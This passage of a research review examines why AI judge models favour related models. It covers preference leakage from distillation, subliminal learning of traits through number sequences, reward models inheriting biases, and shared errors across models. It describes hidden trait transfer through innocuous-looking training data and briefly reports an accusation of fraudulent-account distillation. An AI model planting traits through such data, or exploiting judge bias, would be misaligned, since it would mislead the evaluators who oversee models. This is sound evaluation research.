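GPT-4 Preview ranked itself one place higher than people ranked it. It ranked the Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than people did, and Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage distorts the ranking even more than a judge's preference for itself. The numbers are far too small to support this. The Vicuna average comes from a total of four places across three models, so the two figures would have been equal if GPT-4 Preview had ranked one of those models one place lower.

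The paper also doesn't report how far the other 37 models moved. Two leaderboards with different questions and judges will rank many models differently, and a shift of one or two places among 41 may be typical. The three Vicuna models were made in much the same way, so they aren't three independent tests. The comparison does show that models distilled from GPT appear on leaderboards judged by GPT-4, which is a good reason to investigate the effect properly.

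### When the judge is the student

The judge may also have learned from another model, as developers often train a small, cheap judge on the verdicts of a large one, its teacher. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a judge favours its teacher's answers. They trained one copy of a Mistral 7B chat model on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations, and another on GPT-3.5's verdicts about the same pairs of answers.

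Both copies then took a test in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer in every pair, after being told to mislead, go off topic or include mistakes. The copy trained on data from GPT-4 chose the better answer in 18.2% of pairs, compared with 26.9% for the copy trained on data from GPT-3.5. With a second set of training data, the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%. The copy trained on GPT-4's data wasn't simply a worse judge, because it agreed with people slightly more often than the other copy on two ordinary tests.

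Both copies did much worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing. The flawed answers were evidently convincing, and the choice of GPT teacher doesn't explain most of the failure. GPT-3.5 is also a relative of GPT-4, so a comparison with a teacher from another developer might have shown a bigger difference.

The researchers repeated the test using only training examples where the two teachers had reached the same verdict, so only their written explanations differed. The judge trained by GPT-4 still did worse, by 5.0 points with the first set of training data and 7.3 with the second. A judge can apparently inherit a preference from its teacher's explanations, even when both teachers give the same verdict.

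### Do newer models behave the same way?

No one appears to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2026. The closest test is small and found no consistent effect. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 exchanges between a dental hygiene student and a coach. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the models' advice in 200 further scenarios on seven qualities, including correctness and safety.

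If Claude favours models trained on its outputs, the scores it gives should rise relative to GPT's as the share or amount of Claude's data grows, for both the Qwen and Granite models. None of the seven qualities showed this rise for both models. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, the gap between Claude's higher score and GPT's grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen model but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite model. Of the 14 changes across the seven qualities and two models, three were clearly in the predicted direction, six were clearly in the opposite direction and five could have been zero.

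This is weak evidence against the effect, because every training set consisted entirely of Claude's answers. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach a model Claude's style, another 2,800 would change little, and Claude might favour all six versions equally. Claude gave all six higher correctness scores than GPT did, but that could be general leniency. Including models trained on another teacher's answers would have distinguished favouritism from leniency. Both judges also used Claude's own answer as the reference for correctness and completeness, which could have led GPT to favour answers resembling Claude's. No dental expert graded the advice.

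*RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge pairs of model-generated conversations. When GPT-5.5 generated the conversations, it ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 generated them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the other judges' ranks barely changed. Current models therefore still have an advantage when judging material they wrote. The study didn't test models trained on the generator's outputs, so it doesn't show whether they share this advantage.

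### Relatives with a different brand

Distillation across developers makes models related in ways you can't tell from their family names. Some cases are public, such as Vicuna, or the Granite and Qwen models that DeShong and colleagues trained on Claude's answers, while others emerge only through accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported the accusation the next day, attributing the figures to Anthropic.

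If the accusation is correct, some of these developers' models may have been trained on Claude's outputs. A Claude judge might then favour them, as Gemini favoured its Mistral student. But we can't tell from a count of exchanges which models were trained on them or what share of the training data they made up, and the leakage score depends heavily on that share.

Undisclosed distillation also makes family preference harder to measure. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) is a set of programming problems that DeepSeek models generated and checked. Its developers expected this process to favour DeepSeek models, so they tracked how several models' scores changed at each stage on a sample of 3,600 problems. The checking stage, which DeepSeek-R1 carried out, helped R1, but it helped OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. The developers conclude that the bias depends on size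 and reasoning ability as well as family, and that it will become harder to measure as AI companies continue to distil one another's models.

Barring judges from the candidate's own company doesn't stop a judge from scoring a model trained on its outputs. *CoEval* (2026) describes a system for ranking models on custom tasks that uses such a rule, and argues that same-family preference therefore can't enter the ranking. But the rule would still let Gemini 1.5 Flash judge the Mistral model trained on 30,000 of its answers, because it would treat the two as coming from different vendors.

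## Do shared architecture, starting weights or feedback matter too?

Papers often attribute family preference to shared architecture and data without separating the two. In experiments that vary what two models share, one model picks up another's traits far more easily when both start from the same finished weights. These experiments also show that the language model a judge is built on affects what it rewards, and that shared feedback makes judges more alike. There is much less evidence on architecture alone. Nearly all of this work measures how traits and values pass between models, not whether a judge scores related models' outputs higher than they deserve.

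### Starting weights

The main evidence on starting weights comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from training data that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first described this in 2025 and published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining replies and ask the student to name its favourite animal.

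Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tried this with Qwen2.5 7B as both teacher and student. After training, the student chose cats in 91.1% of its replies, up from 3.1% before. A second student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, chose cats in 2.9%.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model, and they offered a theorem to explain why. In its simplest form, both models start from the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. The matrix J describes how a small change in the weights alters the outputs that the student copies, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first training step is

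step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. It moves the student towards that change whenever the change affects the outputs being copied. Suppose the teacher and student each start with two weights at 0, and training the teacher to like cats moves its weights to 1 and 2. If a model's output on a number task is the sum of its weights, the teacher gives 3 and the student gives 0. Training the student to match the teacher's output raises both of its weights, which also moves it towards liking cats.

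If the two models start out very different, most of the differences between them have nothing to do with cats, and reducing those differences needn't pass on the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the related argument that the link between a trait and particular numbers is close to arbitrary, so only models with very similar internal structures are likely to share that link.

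The theorem covers only the first training step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked the later steps with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no meaning, trained a teacher on digits, and trained a student to copy only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, although it had never trained on one. In 78% of its training steps, the student moved slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that movement from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing. In a similar test by Li, Ying and colleagues, a student reached 75% when it shared the teacher's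 starting weights and 10% when it didn't.

#### How reliable is the effect?

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually also when the student's system prompt changed between training and testing. They didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

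Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the explanation. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that smaller add-ons passed on the trait more strongly. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also pass on the trait, but only with far more data. The effect therefore isn't unique to LoRA, though a developer who fine-tunes a whole model on a modest dataset may never see it.

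#### Must the models share their weights?

"Starting weights" can mean two things. Two chat models may start from the same finished base model, the condition Cloud and colleagues describe. Or two base models may start pretraining from the same random numbers and then diverge. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated these cases in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* using Pythia and OLMo, small open models whose developers published versions with different random starts, data orders and training texts.

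The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher did. That share would rarely exceed 6% by chance. The last column gives the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal among the runs that passed this test.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
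|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, 160 million weights** | | |
| Finished base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random start, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not random start | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| **OLMo, 1 billion weights** | | |
| Finished base model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Random start, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Training text, but not random start | 48% | 3.4 points |
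| Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| **One Pythia model and one OLMo model** | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, so no single shared factor is necessary for it. But sharing a finished base model had by far the largest effect. Starting from the same random weights helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it made no visible difference once the training texts differed. The Pythia results may overstate how much transfer happens in practice, because the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

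Other attempts to pass traits between unrelated models have mostly failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals would transfer between Qwen and OLMo chat models, in either direction, and found that none did. A Qwen student trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, and used ordinary written answers instead of numbers. In its strongest test, a Qwen student's accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8% after it trained on answers from a Qwen teacher that had practised counting. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family ended at 9.5%, almost exactly where it began.

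The training method also matters. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than only the words it chose, students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include the animal names, so the signal is less hidden. In one test with a teacher and student of different sizes, almost no transfer remained after the researchers removed the animal names.

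None of these students judged answers or had their own answers judged. The preference leakage experiments showed that a judge can favour a student that doesn't share its weights. Shared weights might strengthen the preference, since a student that starts from the judge's weights could pick up more of its habits. Researchers could test this by training two students on the judge's answers, one starting from the judge's base model and one from an unrelated model, and comparing the judge's marks for each student with those of outside judges.

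### What a judge inherits from its base model

Reward models provide closer evidence because they are judges. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, which developers use to train chat models towards higher-scoring answers. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

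In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words associated with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

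Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma reward models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama reward models, they included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

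These reward models came from several developers, who might have used different feedback, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. The same difference already appeared in the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama models gave to these words, including the versions without chat training, so it predates the feedback.

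The researchers also compared the chat models directly, scoring each word by

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma answers with the word and q is the probability that Llama does. The logarithms measure how much more likely Llama is to use the word, and the first part of the formula stops words that neither model would ever use from dominating the list. "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50. "Love" had −0.39, the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion weights.

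So a Llama reward model tends to give higher scores to the kind of word that a Llama chat model is more likely to write. On questions like these, that would lead a reward model to favour its own family's answers even if it could not recognise the author. But this is an inference, because Christian and colleagues scored single words and short phrases, not answers written by Llama and Gemma models.

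Their title credits pretraining, but the experiment can't show which part of the base model is responsible. Llama and Gemma differ in training text, architecture, vocabulary and size, and any of these could contribute. Base models also differ in skill, so some disagreements between families reflect ability rather than values. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B judged maths answers better than ones built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

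### Learning from the same feedback

Shared feedback can make judges with different base models more alike. As Christian and colleagues trained their two reward models on the same preferences, the one built on Gemma raised its scores for agency words and the one built on Llama raised its scores for communion words. Removing most of the difference between them took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. The same number of pairs didn't close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a training method that deliberately preserves more of the base model.

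Feedback can also carry traits that nobody meant to teach. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) had a biased judge choose between pairs of answers and trained a neutral student on the choices. The student picked up some of the judge's traits, although each choice conveys only one bit of information. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to numerical scores. It compares two students that start from the same weights and train on the same prompts, which cancels out changes that any such training would cause. One student's judge is instructed to love elephants, and the other's is instructed to love a different animal. Neither study settles whether the effect depends on shared weights, because the main judge in the scoring study is the student's own base model and the preference-label study left tests across architectures to future work.

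There is some evidence that preference data can affect unrelated models in the same way. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which filters an existing set of preference pairs. It keeps the pairs where an instruction such as "you love owls" would most increase a model's preference for the winning answer. A student trained on these pairs tends to acquire the trait in the instruction, although no model wrote any new text for the training. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened across model families.

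It is less clear whether a judge favours the models it helped to train. In the preference leakage experiments, a student trained on its teacher's choices gained little or nothing when that teacher judged it.

Malik and colleagues found a different advantage of relatedness, in how well reward models train a chat model. They used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, and tested the results on nine sets of tasks. Before this training, Tülu averaged 54.1. Reasonably good reward models built on Tülu itself raised the average to about 60, almost regardless of their scores on the researchers' benchmark. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct did significantly worse, even when their benchmark scores were higher.

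Tülu and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the Llama 3.1 base model, so they share an architecture, pretraining text and starting weights. The difference must come from the later training.

The researchers measured how well Tülu performed after training, not whether the reward models scored it too generously, so this result isn't evidence of favouritism. An equal undeserved bonus for every Tülu answer would hardly change the outcome, because training depends on how Tülu's answers score relative to each other. The advantage must come from how a related reward model ranks those answers. The Llama reward models weren't generally bad at ranking them, though. When 113 reward models only had to pick the best of 16 Tülu answers, benchmark scores predicted success well, with a correlation of 0.87. The mismatch seems to matter mainly when a model keeps changing in response to the scores.

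### Architecture with the data held fixed

A few studies separate architecture from training data, but they don't test how models judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares two Falcon 3 models of about the same size. One is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which looks back over all the earlier text at each step. The other is a Mamba model, which keeps a running summary of that text. Among base models, which have no chat training, the two Falcon models' answers to questions were more similar to each other than to those of Llama or Mistral transformers. This suggests that architecture matters less than training, but the comparison used existing models and didn't control for differences in their training data.

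*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared transformer, Mamba and RWKV models trained on the same text in the same order, with six random starts for each architecture. The models' behaviour developed through similar phases. However, they trained on only about 2 billion tokens, probably far too few to make a usable judge.

To test whether shared architecture affects judging, researchers could train a transformer and a Mamba model on each of two separate datasets, then give all four models identical instruction training so that they can act as judges. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows that such controlled comparisons are practical at useful model sizes. Its comparisons, which include models with 8 billion weights, change the architecture while keeping the training text, its order, the random seed and the vocabulary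 the same.

Each kind of model would also need a second copy with a different random start. One set of copies would write answers and the other would judge them, so that no judge marks its own work. Researchers would then remove each judge's general leniency and each candidate's general strength, leaving the extra support g that a particular judge gives a particular candidate. For a transformer trained on dataset 1, the results might look like these invented figures:

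| Candidate | What it shares with the judge | Extra support (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, dataset 1 | Architecture and data | +0.05 |
| Mamba, dataset 1 | Data only | +0.03 |
| Transformer, dataset 2 | Architecture only | −0.03 |
| Mamba, dataset 2 | Neither | −0.05 |

The effect of data is the average for the two candidates that share the judge's data minus the average for the two that don't, or 0.04 − (−0.04) = 0.08. The effect of architecture, calculated the same way, is 0.01 − (−0.01) = 0.02. In this example, data matters four times as much as architecture, but a study of ordinary model families would measure only the combined gap of 0.10 between the first row and the last.

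The answers would still need human ratings or a program to check them. Starting weights would need a separate test, since a transformer and a Mamba model can't start from the same weights. Training half of the models with one reward model and half with another could add feedback as a third factor.

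## Does the family name matter, or how alike two models behave?

On questions with right and wrong answers, AI judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes they do, even when the judge and the model come from different developers. Family matters partly because related models tend to share mistakes. But strong models from different developers share many mistakes too, so a judge from another family isn't necessarily independent. Shared mistakes explain much less about judges' preferences for a style or tone.

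### Measuring how alike two models are

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues compare models by functional similarity rather than family name. They measure how much two models give the same answers, especially the same wrong answers, beyond what chance would predict.

Simple agreement is a poor measure because good models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on about 81% of them by chance. An older measure called error consistency, which researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

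error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected by chance is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 60 right:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 45 |
| Only the first model right | 15 |
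| Only the second model right | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 15 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 10 |

Observed agreement is 0.70 and chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so error consistency is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. But this measure counts the last row as agreement, even though the models gave different answers.

Goel and colleagues keep the formula but count only identical answers as agreement, which lowers observed agreement to 0.60. Chance agreement also falls, to 0.36 + 0.16 ÷ 3 = 0.413, because two independent models that are both wrong will pick the same one of three wrong options only a third of the time. The similarity is then (0.60 − 0.413) ÷ (1 − 0.413), or about 0.32. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree.

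The full measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), also uses the probability that each model gives every option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the results:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

CAPA replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability the model gives to the correct option. If one model splits its probability 0.49 to 0.51 between two options and another splits it 0.51 to 0.49, their top answers differ, but CAPA treats the two models as nearly the same.

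As a side effect, CAPA rises with the models' confidence as well as their likeness. Suppose two identical models always give the correct option a probability of 0.6 and divide the rest equally among the other three. Their observed agreement is 0.36 + 3 × 0.133², or 0.413, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so their similarity is zero even though they never differ.

### Do judges favour the models they resemble?

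Goel and colleagues tested nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families on answers from 39 models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, and the researchers kept the 8,707 that made sense without the options. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the chosen options to calculate how similar each model was to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the options or an answer key. The comparison leaves out each judge's own answers.

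The more a candidate resembled a judge, the more of its answers the judge marked correct, with an average correlation of 0.84. (An appendix gives 0.9 for what seems to be the same comparison.) Much of this correlation could reflect better answers, since strong candidates answer more accurately and also resemble strong judges more. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations between the marks and the similarity scores, controlling for each candidate's accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B. All nine were statistically significant, though the confidence interval for Llama 3.3 70B runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

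A regression shows how large the effect is. For Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, it gives

share marked correct = 0.06 + 0.47 × similarity + 1.04 × accuracy

If two candidates are equally accurate and one scores 0.1 higher on similarity, this judge would mark about 5 percentage points more of that candidate's answers correct. The difference ranges from 4 to 12 points across the nine judges and tends to be larger for small judges.

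In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had chosen the right option more often (51% against 41%). Qwen2.5 7B may have deserved some of its higher score. The models reasoned step by step in their free-text answers but not when choosing options. When a panel of five judges marked the free text using the answer key, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did better than expected from their multiple-choice results. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore probably understates how good Qwen2.5 7B's free-text answers were. The partial correlations also use that accuracy as a control, and the panel's marks would have been a better one.

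The regression also has no term for family, so for most judges we can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of a shared family name. Of the 38 candidates that each Qwen judge marked, 13 were other Qwen2.5 models. But none of the 39 candidates came from Mistral, so the judge Ministral 8B had no related models to favour. Its partial correlation was 0.60, slightly above the average of 0.53. This is good evidence that similarity matters even without a shared family name.

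### Why shared mistakes get through

If a judge without an answer key simply accepts any answer that matches its own, a candidate's score is wrong by

marked accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where only the candidate is right

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two candidates, one related to the judge and one unrelated, each answer 60 correctly. For each candidate, the judge is also right on 55 of those 60, and both are wrong on 15 other questions. On those 15, the related candidate gives the same wrong answer as the judge 12 times and the unrelated one does so 9 times. If the judge marks answers that match its own as correct, it gives the related candidate 67 points and the unrelated one 64, and the three-point difference comes entirely from shared mistakes.

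In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used real answers from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. They treated the answers of each company's most accurate model as the key for marking the other models. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answer was wrong. The calculation uses only the chosen options, so style can't have contributed. A real judge also reads the candidate's reasoning and may change its answer as a result, so the effect on its marks could be smaller.

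A later study tried to predict which candidates a judge would overrate. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared 18 models from six families and used three of them, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, as judges. Their first measure gives more weight to shared failures on easy questions:

excess shared failure = average of (1 − d) × (F₁F₂ − p₁p₂)

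F is 1 if a model fails the question and 0 if it doesn't, d is the share of other models that fail, and p is a model's probability of failing a question of that difficulty. When both models fail (F = 1 for each), the question contributes 1 − d multiplied by 1 minus the product of their p values. An easy question with d and both p values at 0.1 contributes 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, and a hard question with all three at 0.9 contributes 0.1 × 0.19, or 0.02. A second measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, adjusting for wrong options that attract most models.

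The researchers calculated both measures on biology and psychology questions, then had the judges mark answers about law and business. When a candidate shared more failures with a judge, the judge's "correct" verdicts on that candidate tended to be less reliable than those it gave in general. The rank correlations were 0.51 and 0.52, and they were still 0.44 and 0.46 when the judges marked maths answers.

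These correlations may partly reflect how weak the candidates were. If an impartial judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 92% of the answers it accepts will be right for a candidate with 80% accuracy, but only 75% for one with 50% accuracy. The weaker candidate looks overrated although the judge treats both alike. Weak candidates also fail more questions, which leaves more room for both measures to rise. A simpler measure is the share of joint failures on which two models give the same answer. It doesn't grow with the number of failures, and it had no significant relationship with the judges' reliability (−0.11). The reported correlations don't adjust for candidates' accuracy, so this study adds less support than it first seems to.

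### How much of family preference can this explain?

Shared mistakes could explain much of the family preference on factual questions when the judge has no answer key. Nobody appears to have measured how much. To do so, researchers would need to compare how the judge rates a related model and an unrelated one when both make the same mistake.

Shared mistakes are a weaker explanation for open-ended answers, because whether a letter should sound warm is a matter of taste, which models can't get wrong. Multiple-choice tests can't detect shared tastes. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a shared style may also affect judges' marks, and that they haven't shown similarity causes higher marks. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less like the judge without making it worse.

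Results in earlier sections also suggest that shared mistakes are not the only factor. Llama models share many errors, yet Spiliopoulou and colleagues, using human ratings as the reference, found no family preference in Llama judges. In the preference leakage experiments, judges favoured their own student models much more on writing tasks than on maths, where shared wrong answers should matter most.

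GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2's preference for each other's image captions is harder to explain. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* suggests that the two developers may have trained their models towards similar standards, or that one model may have been trained on data from the other. The researchers can't tell which, because the developers haven't disclosed enough about the training.

### Which models share mistakes?

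Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The table shows the averages on two leaderboards and how much agreement rises when the models have something in common. The last row adds up the relevant terms of their regression.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
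| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Almost every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, even when the models came from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing both a company and an architecture added about 14 points to this agreement, nearly three times the effect of accuracy. On HELM, accuracy had about six times the effect of sharing a company. A family name is therefore a useful clue, but on HELM two strong models from rival companies would typically agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company.

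Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and on a set of reasoning tasks. The trend remained when they used only the models' top answers, so it doesn't depend on CAPA's sensitivity to confidence. A different measure, which compares the models' probabilities without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

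Instruction tuning may be part of the reason, since the trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Among base models, the Falcon 3 transformer was most similar to its Mamba sibling, but among instruction-tuned models it was more similar to Llama (0.17) and Mistral (0.16) than to its sibling (0.11). Instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident, which probably raises all three scores, but the change in ranking suggests that developers' instruction data may make unrelated models more alike.

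Faulty answer keys offer a less worrying explanation. If the key is wrong, strong models will agree on the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got "wrong". On some of these, every model chose the same option out of the nine marked wrong, so the key may well be wrong. Faulty keys should matter most on the questions that fewest models answer correctly, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on the hardest questions. Faulty keys therefore probably don't explain the whole trend.

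More recent models seem to share mistakes across developers too. Kuai and colleagues found links between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as strong links within families such as Llama. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Shared errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

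*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. But forecasting exaggerates the similarity, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who sensibly thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

### Can outputs reveal how models are related?

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. Several methods are designed to detect such connections from what models write rather than from what developers disclose.

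Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a technique that geneticists use to build family trees. They give each model 128 fragments of text, cut off partway through, and sample 32 continuations of each. They compare only the first four characters, because models divide words into tokens differently. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ ÷ √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are how often each model produces a given continuation, and the sums cover all continuations of all fragments. Suppose there is one fragment, "The cat slept on the". One model continues with "sofa" 75% of the time and "roof" 25%, and the other splits evenly between them. S is then 0.5 ÷ √(0.625 × 0.5), or about 0.89. The distance between the models is −log S, here about 0.11, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

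Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and most families formed clear clusters. For five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history is public, the method recovered the correct tree from mathematical text, but with code it put the root in the wrong place. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model appeared close together even though they aren't related by descent, probably because their developers all trained them on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The method is also less reliable for models available only through a chat service, as many of the most widely used judges are, because the service adds hidden text to each prompt.

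Other researchers test directly whether one model derives from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the derivations their test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all the derived models. But the largest model tested had only 4 billion weights, far fewer than most judges have. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspected descendant, but from the original model it needs the scores for every possible next token. Outsiders usually can't get these scores for a closed model.

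Distillation is harder to trace, because a student needn't share any weights with its teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Shared phrases alone were an unreliable guide, but students did copy their teachers' grammatical patterns, such as an adjective and a noun followed by a particular kind of verb phrase. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) instead compares a student with the model it was before distillation. This helps to isolate what the student learned from its teacher, but it requires access to the earlier model. The researchers also struggled to find test pairs that were certain to be unrelated, since developers may already have distilled many leading models from one another.

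Classifiers can also learn to recognise individual models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained one on different models' responses to the same prompts, and reports very high accuracy at identifying which model wrote a text. The classifier had some success even with only the first few tokens. Models it confuses with one another presumably write alike, so it might be useful for studying shared style, but it doesn't establish descent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that methods based on output similarity are not always reliable for deciding whether two models are independent.

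No one appears to have used any of these methods to predict which models a judge will favour. Yax and colleagues used their distances to predict benchmark scores, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores, but those scores measure how good a model is, not how a judge treats it. A direct test would be fairly easy because all the models in the experiment by Goel and colleagues have public weights. Researchers could calculate the PhyloLM distance between each judge and candidate, then check whether it improves predictions of the judge's marks that already account for the candidate's accuracy, the mistakes it shares with the judge and its family name.

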